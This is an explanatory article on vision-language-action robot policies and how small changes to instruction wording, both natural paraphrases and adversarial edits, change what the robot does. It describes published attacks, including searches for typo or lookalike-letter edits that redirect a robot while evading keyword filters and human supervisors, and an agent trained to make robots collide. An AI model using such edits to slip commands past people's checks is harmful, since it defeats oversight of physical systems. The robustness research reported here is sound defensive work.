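# Adversarial instruction edits against vision-language-action policies: how small changes of wording change what a robot does

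## How does a robot policy turn an instruction into movement?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions. Researchers usually build one by taking a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robots that people steered by hand. Google's RT-2 established this approach in 2023. VLA policies are appealing because anyone who can type a request can operate the robot.

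It also means that the robot's behaviour depends on how someone words the request. Few people will phrase a task exactly as it appears in the training data, and an attacker can choose a phrasing on purpose. An adversarial edit is a change of wording chosen to make the policy behave badly. It may be as small as a synonym or a misspelling, and it leaves the network, the robot's controller and the scene unchanged. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026), a robot was instructed to put a bowl on a stove. After a small change to the instruction, the robot put the bowl on a plate, though the new text didn't mention one. Most experiments of this kind date from 2025 and 2026 and ran in simulation.

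### One episode, query by query

Take the unedited instruction, "put the bowl on the stove", and follow one complete attempt at the task, which roboticists call a rollout.

A tokeniser first splits the instruction into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers for each. A vision encoder converts the camera image into vectors too. In OpenVLA, an open policy with 7 billion parameters that much of the later work builds on, the encoder turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 vectors, one per patch. A small network called a projector then maps these into the same space as the text vectors. The two sets are joined into a single sequence, with a handful of text vectors and 256 image vectors, or 512 if the robot also has a wrist camera. A transformer processes the whole sequence, and its attention layers let each position use information from others, which is how the word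 "stove" can affect the movement of an arm.

What comes out, for a single arm, is seven numbers per time step: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. Most newer policies predict several time steps in one go. That short sequence is an action chunk. The controller carries out the first few actions of the chunk, the camera takes a new picture, and the controller queries the policy again with the new picture and the same six words. This is replanning. In slightly simplified notation, Puthumanaillam and colleagues write the loop as

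$$s_{k+1} = F_m\big(s_k,\ \text{first } m \text{ actions of } \pi(o_k, \ell)\big)$$

Here $s_k$ is the physical state at the $k$-th query, $o_k$ is what the cameras record of it, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $F_m$ is the effect of carrying out $m$ actions. The policy $\pi$ is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed. The instruction $\ell$ is the only input to the policy that stays the same from query to query.

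Policies differ in how often they replan. The original OpenVLA predicts one action per query. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant, predicts eight in its LIBERO version and executes them all. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, predicts 50 but executes only 16 or 25 before the next query, depending on the robot, so it is queried every 0.8 or 0.5 seconds. In a rollout of up to 600 time steps, a policy that executes eight actions per query receives the same instruction text up to 75 times, and one that executes a single action per query receives it up to 600 times.

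OpenVLA also has no memory of the episode. Its input at each step is only one image and the instruction (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). If an odd word sends the gripper slightly to the left at the start, the next query includes an image of the gripper further left but no record of the mistake. A changed word therefore affects later actions both through the instruction, which is repeated at every query, and through the image, which depends on earlier actions.

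The text matters more at some moments than at others. In the bowl episode, the reach and the grasp would look much the same if the instruction were "put the bowl on the plate"; the destination starts to matter once the bowl is in the gripper. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, measured this by computing, at each step, how strongly the predicted action responds to the text vectors compared with the image vectors. They found that the influence of language was concentrated in a subset of steps, while other steps barely depended on it.

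### Three ways of producing the numbers

A language model outputs tokens, but a robot arm needs quantities such as "1.3 centimetres forward". Common policies produce these quantities by choosing discrete action tokens that are decoded into numbers, by predicting the numbers directly, or by gradually turning random noise into a chunk, which is a short sequence of actions.

OpenVLA represents actions as discrete tokens. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the designers took the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data for each of the seven action dimensions and divided it into 256 equal bins. They then overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary so that each stands for a bin. The network produces an action as seven tokens, one after another. This is slow, at about four actions per second on a data-centre GPU.

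OpenVLA-OFT keeps the same backbone but replaces the output stage with direct regression. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) feed the network empty placeholders, one for each number in the chunk, and a small output network converts the final vector at each placeholder into a continuous value. A single pass produces all 56 numbers of an eight-step chunk. Single-pass generation and chunking together raised the rate of action generation 26-fold.

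π0 uses flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, start from a chunk $A^0$ filled with random noise and refine it in ten steps of size $\delta = 0.1$:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

At each step, the network $v_\theta$ predicts a direction from the current noisy chunk and an observation $o$, which includes the images, the text and the robot's joint positions. In training, the researchers mix a demonstrated chunk $A$ with noise $\varepsilon$ to get $\tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$, and the network learns to predict $A - \varepsilon$, the straight-line direction from the noise to the demonstration. (The paper prints $\varepsilon - A$, but only $A - \varepsilon$ fits its update rule.) If the demonstrated value is 4 and the noise is 1, the direction is 3, and ten steps of 0.3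 lead from 1 to 4.

π0.5, the successor to π0, also generates actions by flow matching, and *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) credits its better performance in unfamiliar settings to training on a more varied mixture of data. NVIDIA's GR00T models, designed for humanoid robots, likewise attach a flow-matching head to a vision-language model.

In principle, the noise-based methods have an advantage when several movements would be right, because they can represent a whole distribution of chunks, while regression returns a single one. This advantage hardly appears on the standard simulated tasks. When Kim and colleagues trained the same backbone with each method, the average success rate was 95.3% with regression and 95.4% with diffusion.

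The choice of decoder affects how one can study the effects of wording. OpenVLA assigns a probability to every bin, so an experimenter can see how probable the model rated each action and can draw repeated samples. OpenVLA-OFT is deterministic by design, apart from small numerical variation on the hardware. A flow-matching policy starts from fresh noise each time, so identical inputs can produce different action chunks, and a comparison between two wordings has to account for that variation.

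### Learning from demonstrations

All of these policies learn mainly by behavioural cloning, that is, by imitating recorded actions. A demonstration is a recording of someone steering the robot through a task, with the images and the actions stored at each time step, plus a text label. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, give the objective in a general form. For a VLA policy with parameters $\theta$ and $N$ demonstrations it becomes

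$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(o_t^i,\ell^i),\,A_t^i\big)$$

where $A_t^i$ is the action or chunk that the demonstrator actually performed. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the decoder. OpenVLA uses cross-entropy on the action tokens, which is low when the network gives high probability to the demonstrator's bin. OpenVLA-OFT uses the mean absolute difference (L1), and π0 the squared error in the predicted direction.

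The instruction $\ell^i$ enters this formula only as an input. Each term trains the policy to produce the right action for one particular string, but no term requires the same action for a paraphrase. If a task always carries the same label in training, the objective does not specify how the policy should respond to other phrasings.

Training normally has two stages. The policy first learns from a large set of robot data, which for OpenVLA meant 27 passes through 970,000 real robot episodes. Someone with a new robot or new tasks then fine-tunes the policy by training it further on a much smaller set of demonstrations. OpenVLA's fine-tuning experiments on real Franka arms used 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights unchanged and train only small added matrices, a method called LoRA. In OpenVLA's tests, LoRA trained 1.4% as many parameters as full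 fine-tuning and reached 68.2% success, compared with 69.7% for full fine-tuning. With 33 rollouts per method, that difference is too small to show that either method is better.

A policy can reach a low imitation loss without using the text. Kim and colleagues saw this on a real two-armed robot that was told which of three ingredients to scoop or which of three objects to put in a pot. Their full policy scales and shifts the image features by amounts computed from the instruction, a technique called FiLM. Without FiLM, the robot went for the named target 33% of the time, no better than chance. They attribute this to accidental patterns in the camera images, which the policy could learn to use in training instead of the words. The tests were small, with 12 trials on one task and 24 on the other.

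### LIBERO and SIMPLER

Most of the measurements come from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with a Franka arm at a table or in a kitchen. Liu and colleagues built it in 2023 to study how robots learn tasks one after another, and it contains 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Work on VLA policies mostly uses four suites of ten tasks:

- LIBERO-Spatial: the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and the instruction picks one out by its location.
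- LIBERO-Object: each task is to pick up and place a different object.
- LIBERO-Goal: the objects and their layout are the same in all ten tasks, and only the goal differs. "Put the bowl on the stove" belongs here.
- LIBERO-Long: longer tasks, with varied objects and scenes.

A LIBERO task file stores the instruction and the definition of success as separate entries. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the goal entry requires the drawer to be open and the bowl to be inside it. The simulator checks these conditions against the physical state and ends the rollout once they all hold. This makes LIBERO convenient for testing language, because an experimenter can rewrite the instruction without changing the scene or the scoring. However, the score does not depend on how the robot reaches the goal, so a rollout that knocks over a bottle on the way to the stove still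 counts as a success if the bowl ends up in the right place.

Each task has exactly one instruction string. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, point out that the released LIBERO versions of the OpenVLA policies were trained on ten strings per suite and that the benchmark tests them on the same ten, character for character. Each of these strings is a training instruction. The scores below are percentages, all for training instructions. The π0.5 scores come from Dong and colleagues, and the others from Kim and colleagues.

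| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| π0 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| π0.5 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 93.4 | 96.9 |

OpenVLA uses a single camera here, while OpenVLA-OFT also uses a wrist camera and the robot's joint positions, so differences in decoding don't fully explain the gap between them. Success rates like these usually come from 500 rollouts per suite, and some of the language experiments use far fewer. A 95% interval on a success rate is a range computed by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole test. Li and colleagues measured 85.6% for OpenVLA on Spatial over 250 rollouts, with a 95% interval of 80.7% to 89.4%.

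High scores on LIBERO are weaker evidence of language understanding than one might expect. In the original paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with bare labels such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in performance on LIBERO-Long. Their policies were much smaller than today's and were not built on a vision-language model, so the result does not carry over directly. But it does show that a policy can do well on these tasks by using the instruction only to identify the task.

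SIMPLER (also called SimplerEnv) simulates common real-robot set-ups. In its four Bridge tasks, a WidowX arm puts a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, a green block on a yellow one and an eggplant in a basket. Researchers use SIMPLER in place of real robots because its scores correlate strongly with real-robot results, as *Chain of World* (2026) notes.

### How far apart are two action chunks?

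Success rates need many rollouts. To see what a change of wording does at a single moment, one can query the policy twice with the same image and two different texts, and compare the chunks. The dimensions have different units, so Li and colleagues scale each by the usual spread $s$ of that dimension in the policy's action data, then average over the $H$ time steps of the chunk:

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left\lVert \frac{A_h-B_h}{s}\right\rVert_2$$

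The division is done separately in each dimension, and the double bars denote straight-line length. Here is an invented example with two time steps and three dimensions.

| | Forward (cm) | Left (cm) | Gripper (1 open, 0 closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk A, step 1 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Chunk B, step 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Chunk A, step 2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Chunk B, step 2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Usual spread $s$ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

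At step 1 the differences are 1.2 and −1.6 centimetres, which scale to 0.6 and −0.8 and give a length of 1.0. At step 2 only the gripper differs, by 1, which scales to 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The distance is the average of the two steps, so $d = 1.75$. Without scaling, the forward and sideways differences at step 1, which combine to 2.0 centimetres in a straight line, would have counted twice as much as the gripper closing too early.

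The formula averages over the whole chunk, including actions that the robot may discard when it replans. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore compare only the actions that the robot will execute. With either version, a large distance need not mean failure, since two quite different paths can both bring the bowl to the stove. A small distance at the moment of release can also be enough to make the bowl miss the stove.

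## What counts as a small edit that keeps the meaning?

Whether a failed rollout counts against a policy depends on the task the new wording describes. If someone mistypes "stove" and the robot leaves the bowl on the plate, the policy has failed, but the same action is correct if the instruction said "plate". An experimenter therefore needs a rule for which edits are small and which of those keep the meaning. The number of changed characters is a poor guide to whether the task has changed.

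### Size, meaning and origin

One way to sort edits is by the unit of text they change. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent to make robots misbehave by editing their instructions, with a limit on how much it could change. The agent's character edits imitate typing slips or misread print, such as "rnug" for "mug". Its word edits replace, remove or add a word, and its clause edits insert a longer phrase, such as an extra constraint.

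A common measure of size is edit distance, the smallest number of characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Here are five versions of "put the bowl on the stove":

| New wording | Edit distance | What changed | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| put the bowl on the staove | 1 | a typo | same |
| place the bowl on the stove | 4 | a synonym for the verb | same |
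| put the bowl on the hot plate | 7 | another name for the destination | ambiguous |
| put the bowl on the stove carefully | 10 | an added caution | same |
| put the bowl on the plate | 4 | the destination | different |

Turning "stove" into "plate" takes four character edits and changes where the bowl should go. Turning "put" into "place" also takes four but leaves the task the same. Adding "carefully" is harmless too, yet it has the largest edit distance in the table.

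"Hot plate" is harder to classify. It can mean a small electric cooker, so it is a fair name for a stove, but it can also mean a plate that is hot. The LIBERO-Goal scene contains both a stove and a plate, so a robot could reasonably choose either. An experimenter can use such an edit to find out which object a policy chooses, but shouldn't score either choice as an error.

When the edit changes "stove" to "plate", the usual scoring becomes misleading, because the LIBERO task file still requires the bowl to be on the stove. A robot that puts the bowl on the plate has followed the new instruction, but the simulator records a failure. A policy that ignored the text and put the bowl on the stove would be scored as a success. A policy is fragile if its behaviour gets worse although the task is still the same, so failing the old goal after this edit is not a sign of fragility.

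Published attacks do not always separate edits that keep an instruction's meaning from edits that change it. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests OpenVLA with VLA-Fool, a suite of text and image attacks. Some of the text edits replace "red" with "blue" or "large" with "small", and others insert "not" or "never". A replacement word must be the same part of speech as the original, which helps keep the sentence grammatical but does not preserve its meaning. After a swap from "red" to "blue", a robot that picks up a blue object is obeying the instruction, and if the scene contains no blue object, no action is correct. Other edits replace an object's name with "it" or "the item", which can leave the instruction ambiguous. Wu and colleagues also allow attribute swaps, and their penalty for conspicuous edits depends on the number of tool calls and changed characters, neither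 of which measures meaning. Failure rates from attacks like these can include both failures caused by fragility to wording and cases where the robot obeyed the edited instruction, and the rates alone do not show how many there are of each.

Edits can also come from different sources, such as ordinary speech, random error or a deliberate search for wordings that cause failures. Readers often can't tell which from the text alone. "Dtove" could be a typo for "stove", since D is next to S on the keyboard, or the result of a search. A Cyrillic "о" in "stove" looks the same on screen as the Latin letter, but nobody would type it by accident on an English keyboard.

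The meaning of a failure rate depends on how the edits were chosen. Tests with ordinary rewordings estimate how often a robot will fail in normal use, while a search shows whether a damaging edit exists among many candidates. Puthumanaillam and colleagues compared random edits with their full search on π0.5 and LIBERO-Goal. Random edits that passed their text checks produced the outcome the attacker wanted in 11.7% of episodes, compared with 95.1% for the full search. The random method needed about 1,850 policy queries per success, far more than one rollout takes, so even 11.7% is not the chance that a single typo redirects the robot.

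### The command-preserving constraint

Puthumanaillam and colleagues spell out in detail which edits they admit. For an original instruction $\ell$, they accept a new text $\ell'$ only if it belongs to the set

$$\{\ell' : C(\ell',\ell)\le\varepsilon,\ \text{Valid}(\ell')=1,\ \text{Leak}(\ell')=0,\ \text{Preserve}(\ell',\ell)=1\}$$

A small edit that keeps the meaning changes little of the wording, leaves the text readable and the original command recognisable, and does not name the attacker's target. For example, if the original command is "put the bowl on the stove" and the attacker wants the bowl on the plate, the edited command must not mention the plate.

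**Bounded change.** $C$ is the edit distance, and the limit $\varepsilon$ is 12 characters for every task. Spaces and capital letters count. This limit is generous for an instruction of 25 characters, because an attacker can replace nearly half of the text. Much of the restriction therefore comes from the other three conditions. The successful edits in the study were typically much smaller than the limit.

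To count as readable, the new text must have at least eight characters and two words, and be at most 12 characters longer than the original. Punctuation and symbols may make up no more than 30% of its non-space characters. It must also contain a recognisable action and at least one object, relation or destination. The filter rejects invisible characters and junk words, but lookalike letters from other alphabets can pass.

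**The edited instruction must not reveal the target.** Before the search starts, the researchers compile a list of forbidden terms. For this target, the list includes "plate", "dish", close misspellings and phrases that refer to the bowl being on the plate. It also includes words that cancel or correct a command, such as "ignore" and "instead". "Put the bowl on the stove, not the plate" is not allowed because it mentions the plate, even though it asks for the correct action.

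**Original command still recognisable.** Here the text has to pass three separate tests. A spelling corrector first compares each unfamiliar word with a vocabulary for the episode, and it makes a correction only if exactly one known word is close enough. For a word of $n$ letters, the permitted distance is

$$r=\min\{2,\ \max\{1,\ \lceil n/4\rceil\}\}$$

"Staove" has six letters, so $n/4$ is 1.5, which rounds up to 2. "Stove" is one edit away, so the corrector restores it. A parser then extracts the verb, the object, the relation and the destination, and all four must match the original. Next, a program compares the text with the list of commands available on the robot, and the original must be the best match by a clear margin. Last, a language model checks whether the text still describes the same task, and its confidence must be at least 0.8. An edit must pass every test, so it is rejected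 if the parser finds a different destination, even if the language model accepts it.

Of the five versions in the table, "staove" and "carefully" pass, and "plate" fails. "Hot plate" also fails, because it contains a forbidden word. The verb "place" is borderline. The procedure corrects spelling, but the paper describes no step that treats synonyms as equal, so the parser might report a changed verb. The constraint mostly allows misspellings, stray spaces and punctuation, lookalike letters and harmless additions, so results obtained under it are better evidence about corrupted text than about natural rewording.

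The parser also has no separate slot for a phrase that picks out one of two identical bowls, although LIBERO-Spatial instructions depend on such phrases. An edit can also be noticeable and still leave the command recognisable, as when an attentive reader sees the extra letter in "staove" but knows the word is "stove".

### Checking the meaning of paraphrases

Edit distance is of little use when the whole instruction is reworded, because most of the characters may change while the task stays the same. Embedding similarity and language-model judges can be used as automatic filters instead.

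An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and the filter keeps a paraphrase if its vector $u$ points in nearly the same direction as the vector $v$ of the training instruction. The usual measure is the cosine,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the directions are identical. The filter is cheap, but it measures general similarity. "Put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" share five of their six words, so their vectors are likely to be close even though the tasks differ. A strict threshold can also throw out correct paraphrases that happen to use unusual words.

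A strict similarity threshold may also distort the result. Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA on 210 paraphrases. Paraphrases with embeddings closer to the training instruction's tended to reduce success less, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). Human labels of whether a paraphrase described the same task had zero correlation with the drop in success. Raising the threshold would therefore probably make OpenVLA look more robust, mainly by selecting wordings that resemble the training text.

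A language model can judge whether two sentences request the same task. Li and colleagues combined this check with a threshold on embedding similarity. They instructed one language model to write paraphrases that preserved every object, attribute, spatial relation and goal, then used a separate model call to judge whether the paraphrases were equivalent. From those that passed both filters, they chose sets that were far apart from one another so that the wording would vary.

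One author then checked all 240 paraphrases used in the evaluation by hand, in shuffled order and without seeing which type or suite each belonged to. A paraphrase passed only if a robot doing exactly what the training instruction said would also have done exactly what the paraphrase said. The author rejected 78 of the 240, or 32%, although the automatic judge had passed them all. In the OpenVLA rollouts with the main set of paraphrases, about 43% of episodes on each of LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object used a rejected wording, compared with 21% on LIBERO-Goal.

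This does not establish that the judge is wrong a third of the time, because the author who assigned the labels knew the study's hypotheses, recorded no reasons, and had no second reader to compare with. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may have been too strict about phrases that identify a bowl by its location. But the disagreement is too large to ignore, and it arose even though the generator had explicit instructions to keep the meaning.

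When Li and colleagues recalculated each loss of success using only the accepted paraphrases, every value stayed inside its original 95% interval. On LIBERO-Goal, the rejected paraphrases reduced OpenVLA's success by 55.8 percentage points and the accepted ones by 31.8. The larger drop is consistent with the policy sometimes following an instruction whose meaning had changed. That cannot explain the 31.8-point drop if the author's labels are right, because the accepted paraphrases kept the original meaning.

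### Who could change the text?

In the threat model used here, the attacker changes the instruction once, before the episode begins, and touches nothing else.

Finding an effective edit takes more access to the policy than delivering one. Puthumanaillam and colleagues assume that the attacker can try candidate texts on the same policy and observe the results. For their tests on a real SO-100 arm, they ran the search on the arm itself and reset the objects by hand between attempts. They acknowledge that this may overstate what an attacker could do against a locked-down system. Wu and colleagues also rely on observed rollouts and don't need access to the policy's internals, while some of the text attacks by Yan and colleagues need the policy's weights and gradients.

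There are several points at which the text could change on its way to the policy:

- The user may phrase the request unusually, mistype it or choose a harmful wording on purpose.
- Speech recognition may mishear a word.
- Translation software may choose a different noun for the destination.
- An upstream planner, usually a language model that breaks a long request into short commands, may write an instruction that the policy has never seen.
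- A compromised interface could alter the text after the user has entered it.

The experiments show the effect of altered text once it reaches the policy. The researchers insert the edited string directly, so the results don't show how often a speech recogniser or a planner would produce it. Wu and colleagues compare some of their character edits to text-scanning errors, but they use these edits as attacks and did not collect them from a real scanner. Deliberate tampering through a planner or an interface is still hypothetical, since none of these experiments involves a real intrusion.

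This threat model excludes image patches, because they change the camera image, and planted trigger words, because they work only if someone has tampered with the policy's training. The edits discussed here leave the apparent task harmless, unlike requests for forbidden acts, which openly ask for something harmful to test whether the system refuses.

### Why not simply command something else?

If nobody looks at the instruction, an attacker who controls the text has no need for misspellings and could just write "put the bowl on the plate". In the redirection study, Puthumanaillam and colleagues attack only those episodes in which the policy completes the attacker's task when told to do so directly. A plain command would therefore have worked in each of them, and the subtle edit gives the attacker no new control over where the bowl ends up.

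A subtle edit helps an attacker when a person or a filter checks the text. As Wu and colleagues point out, robot instructions are short and easy to inspect, so a large rewrite would stand out. A supervisor might approve "put the bowl on the staove" as a harmless request with a typo, and a filter that blocks the word "plate" would let it through. Even a careful reader would not notice a lookalike letter. How much this helps the attacker depends on the check, and a system that accepts only exact matches from an approved list would stop all of these edits. The automatic tests of readability and meaning also don't measure how often a real supervisor would approve a misspelled command.

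Some harmful outcomes may also be impossible to get with a plain command. Wu and colleagues searched for edits that make the robot take needlessly long or collide with things more often. A policy trained on ten household tasks may not be able to follow "bump into the cabinet", so an attacker could not rely on that command to cause a collision.

The other reply is that these edits can also happen without an attacker. People mistype and rephrase instructions all the time, and can accidentally make the same edit that an attacker could choose on purpose. The sensitivity is therefore worth studying even for a robot that nobody wants to sabotage. But the success rate of a deliberate search is weak evidence of how often such accidents will happen. Measuring that requires tests with wordings that nobody selected for the damage they do.

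## How much does ordinary rewording change success?

Ordinary rewording lowers success rates by anywhere from no measurable amount to more than 50 percentage points, depending on the policy, the task and the words that change. The drop is usually reported as a paraphrase cost, which is the change in success rate, in percentage points, when a paraphrase replaces the training instruction. Language models and volunteers wrote the phrasings in these measurements, not attack algorithms, and every rollout ran in simulation.

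### Changing a single word

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for "single-edit swings", phrasings that ask for the same task and differ by one edit but have significantly different success rates. They tested a π0 model fine-tuned on Bridge data, using SIMPLER, and a π0.5 model fine-tuned on LIBERO. A language model wrote many rephrasings of each task, and a language model then used the results to propose sets of phrases one edit apart. Watts and Cui ran 72 rollouts for each π0 phrase, three on each of 24 object arrangements, and 50 for each π0.5 phrase, on 50 arrangements. They tested competing phrases on the same arrangements so that none had an easier set of scenes.

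π0.5 succeeded in 100% of rollouts with "switch on the stove" and in 2% with "switch on the hot plate". "Hot plate" is ambiguous as a place to put a bowl, but hardly so here, since nobody switches on a dinner plate. Other swings were smaller, and some went in both directions:

| Edit | Policy | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "plate" becomes "dish" | π0.5 | −56 |
| "plate" becomes "dish" | π0 | −19 |
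| "eggplant" becomes "purple eggplant", one task | π0 | +61 |
| "eggplant" becomes "purple eggplant", another task | π0 | −30 |
| "keyboard" becomes "black keyboard" | π0 | +42 |
| "plate" becomes "yellow plate" | π0 | −22 |
| "bowl" becomes "black bowl" | π0.5 | −20 |
| "soda" becomes "pepsi" | π0 | +39 |
| "Pepsi" becomes "pepsi" | π0 | +44 |

Some of these effects carry over to other tasks. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered both policies' success, and "hot plate" failed wherever it appeared. Specific everyday names tended to work better than category words such as "can", "drink" or "thing", even when the specific name was missing from the training data.

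Colour words are less predictable. On the Bridge tasks, adding a colour raised success when the noun was missing from the training text and lowered it when the noun was familiar. On LIBERO, adding a colour only lowered success. No single rule for using "purple" would work for both eggplant tasks. The effect of a capital P is even stranger, because it changes neither the meaning nor the sound of the request.

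These swings don't come from a random sample of rewordings. The language model proposed phrases after seeing which wordings had worked, and Watts and Cui kept only the sets with significant differences. They didn't correct for running many tests, so some of the smaller swings are probably due to chance, though chance can't explain a fall from 100% to 2%. They also discarded eight of the 23 significant π0.5 sets because the less successful phrase might have matched more than one object in the scene.

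For π0.5, swings in success were much easier to find on tasks from the fine-tuning set, where 44% of candidate pairs differed significantly and by at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other tasks. Chance alone would produce a rate of about 5% at the significance threshold used.

### How much can the best phrasing recover?

If wording can make a robot fail a task it is able to do, some failures that look like a lack of skill may be caused by the wording. Watts and Cui tested this with π0 on twelve SIMPLER tasks. π0 did 21 points better on the five tasks whose standard instructions use only nouns that occur in the Bridge training text than on the other seven.

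For each task, a vision-language model wrote 16 rephrasings of the instruction, and the researchers measured how often each one worked. The researchers gave the model these scores and had it write 16 more, then repeated this step once. At 36 rollouts per phrase, this took about 1,700 rollouts per task. Using the best phrase for each task shrank the gap between the two groups to 3 points.

Picking the highest of 48 noisy scores favours phrases that did well by chance. The original scores came from 18 arrangements of the objects, so Watts and Cui tested the winning phrases again on six new arrangements and found the same gain over the standard instruction. Much of the gap therefore came from wording, at least on these twelve tasks. But a user cannot run such a search before making a request, so the 3-point gap shows what the policy can do under the best conditions.

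Policies succeed much less often with the wording people actually use. Watts and Cui showed videos of the twelve tasks to acquaintances aged 11 to 85 and asked how they would request each task from an 8-year-old, an adult and a robot. The participants never saw the standard instructions. They produced 363 distinct phrases, which the researchers kept verbatim, including typing errors.

| Wording given to π0 | Success (%) |
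|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 36.1 |
| Natural phrases from a language model | 26.0 |
| Deliberately convoluted phrases from a language model | 24.5 |
| Phrases from people | 23.0 |

π0 did about as badly with people's own phrasings as with deliberately convoluted wording, even though this version had already trained on several rewordings of each task. The test with people's own phrasings is the closest of these measurements to normal use, although the first row is based on only one phrase per task.

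### Convoluted wording and familiar tasks

The π0.5 results look quite different. On ten LIBERO tasks from its fine-tuning set, convoluted wording reduced success from 97% to 47%. On 18 tasks outside that set, success was 52% with the standard instructions, 50% with natural rephrasings and 48% with convoluted ones, differences too small to distinguish from noise. A floor effect can't explain the lack of a clear drop on these tasks, because success could have fallen much further from 52%.

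Watts and Cui suggest that π0.5 attends to language only where its training has taught it to. That fits the averages, but wording still mattered on some of the unfamiliar tasks. Their best-phrase search raised average success on the 18 tasks from 52% to 66%, although the final check used only 10 to 20 rollouts per task. In one case they report, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. This result presumably comes from a scene outside the fine-tuning set, because "turn on the stove" is a training instruction in LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5's average across ten tasks is far too high for any one task to have a 6% success rate.

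The 50-point loss is also specific to convoluted phrasing. In a separate test on ten fine-tuned tasks, π0.5 succeeded 93.6% of the time with natural rephrasings.

### Which rewordings hurt OpenVLA

Li and colleagues compared several types of rewording on the original OpenVLA, which succeeds 85.6% of the time on LIBERO-Spatial with the training instructions. They ran 250 rollouts for each type and kept one wording throughout each rollout.

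| Type of rewording | Paraphrase cost (points) |
|---|---|
| Word substitution | −14.8 |
| Polite or chatty phrasing | −28.0 |
| Typos and changed capitals | −28.8 |
| Free paraphrase by a language model | −38.0 |
| Restructured sentence | −48.0 |

Restructuring more than halves OpenVLA's success, perhaps because it can move or reword the phrase that tells the two bowls apart. Word substitution lowers success only a little, but Li and colleagues told their generator to preserve every object, so this result is little evidence of what happens when someone uses another name for the stove. Some of the phrases with typos also contained other rewording, so the figure for typos includes the effects of both.

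Newer policies do much better on the same kind of test. Free paraphrases lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 15.6 to 38.0 points across the four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 had measurable drops only on LIBERO-Goal (10.4 and 7.2 points, respectively), where a policy can't infer the task from the image alone.

### LIBERO-Para

The largest of these tests, *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), also uses LIBERO-Goal. It includes 4,092 paraphrases of LIBERO-Goal's ten instructions and leaves everything else unchanged. Kim, Kim and colleagues are a different team from the designers of OpenVLA-OFT.

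The benchmark varies the wording of the action and the names of the objects, separately and together. The action can change in ten ways. Three change individual words, for example by replacing the verb or adding an adverb, two restructure the sentence, and five make the request less direct, for example by phrasing it as a question or a hint. An object's name can change in three ways: an added description ("kitchen stove"), a common synonym ("range") or a looser term that fits the context ("cooking surface"). This gives 43 types of paraphrase, none of which involves typos: 10 change only the action, 3 change only the object and 30 change both. Most types have about 100 paraphrases.

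Gemini 2.5 Pro generated and filtered the sentences. Fifteen people then judged whether each of 205 randomly sampled sentences would lead to the same behaviour as the original. A majority accepted 204, and at least 12 of the 15 accepted 183. Most of the disagreement was about indirect requests.

Kim and colleagues ran every paraphrase with five random seeds on seven policy configurations, for more than 20,000 rollouts per configuration. X-VLA (0.9 billion parameters), VLA-Adapter (0.6 billion) and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (4.7 billion) are other openly released policies. The last column gives the percentage of failures in which the gripper's path was far from any successful path.

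| Policy | Training instruction (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Change (points) | Failures on a different path (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | −22.8 | 92.5 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | −26.2 | 91.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on all four suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | −32.4 | 90.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on Goal only | 97.9 | 64.7 | −33.2 | 95.5 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | −35.7 | 86.3 |
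| π0.5, vision-language part frozen in fine-tuning | 78.6 | 39.1 | −39.5 | 79.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | −51.9 | 92.2 |

Every configuration's success rate fell by at least 22 points when instructions were paraphrased. Model size made little difference, since X-VLA, with about an eighth of the parameters, did almost as well as OpenVLA-OFT. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks made almost no difference either. Freezing the vision-language part of π0.5 lowered its success on both the original instructions and the paraphrases, although freezing might have been expected to preserve what the model had learned about synonyms.

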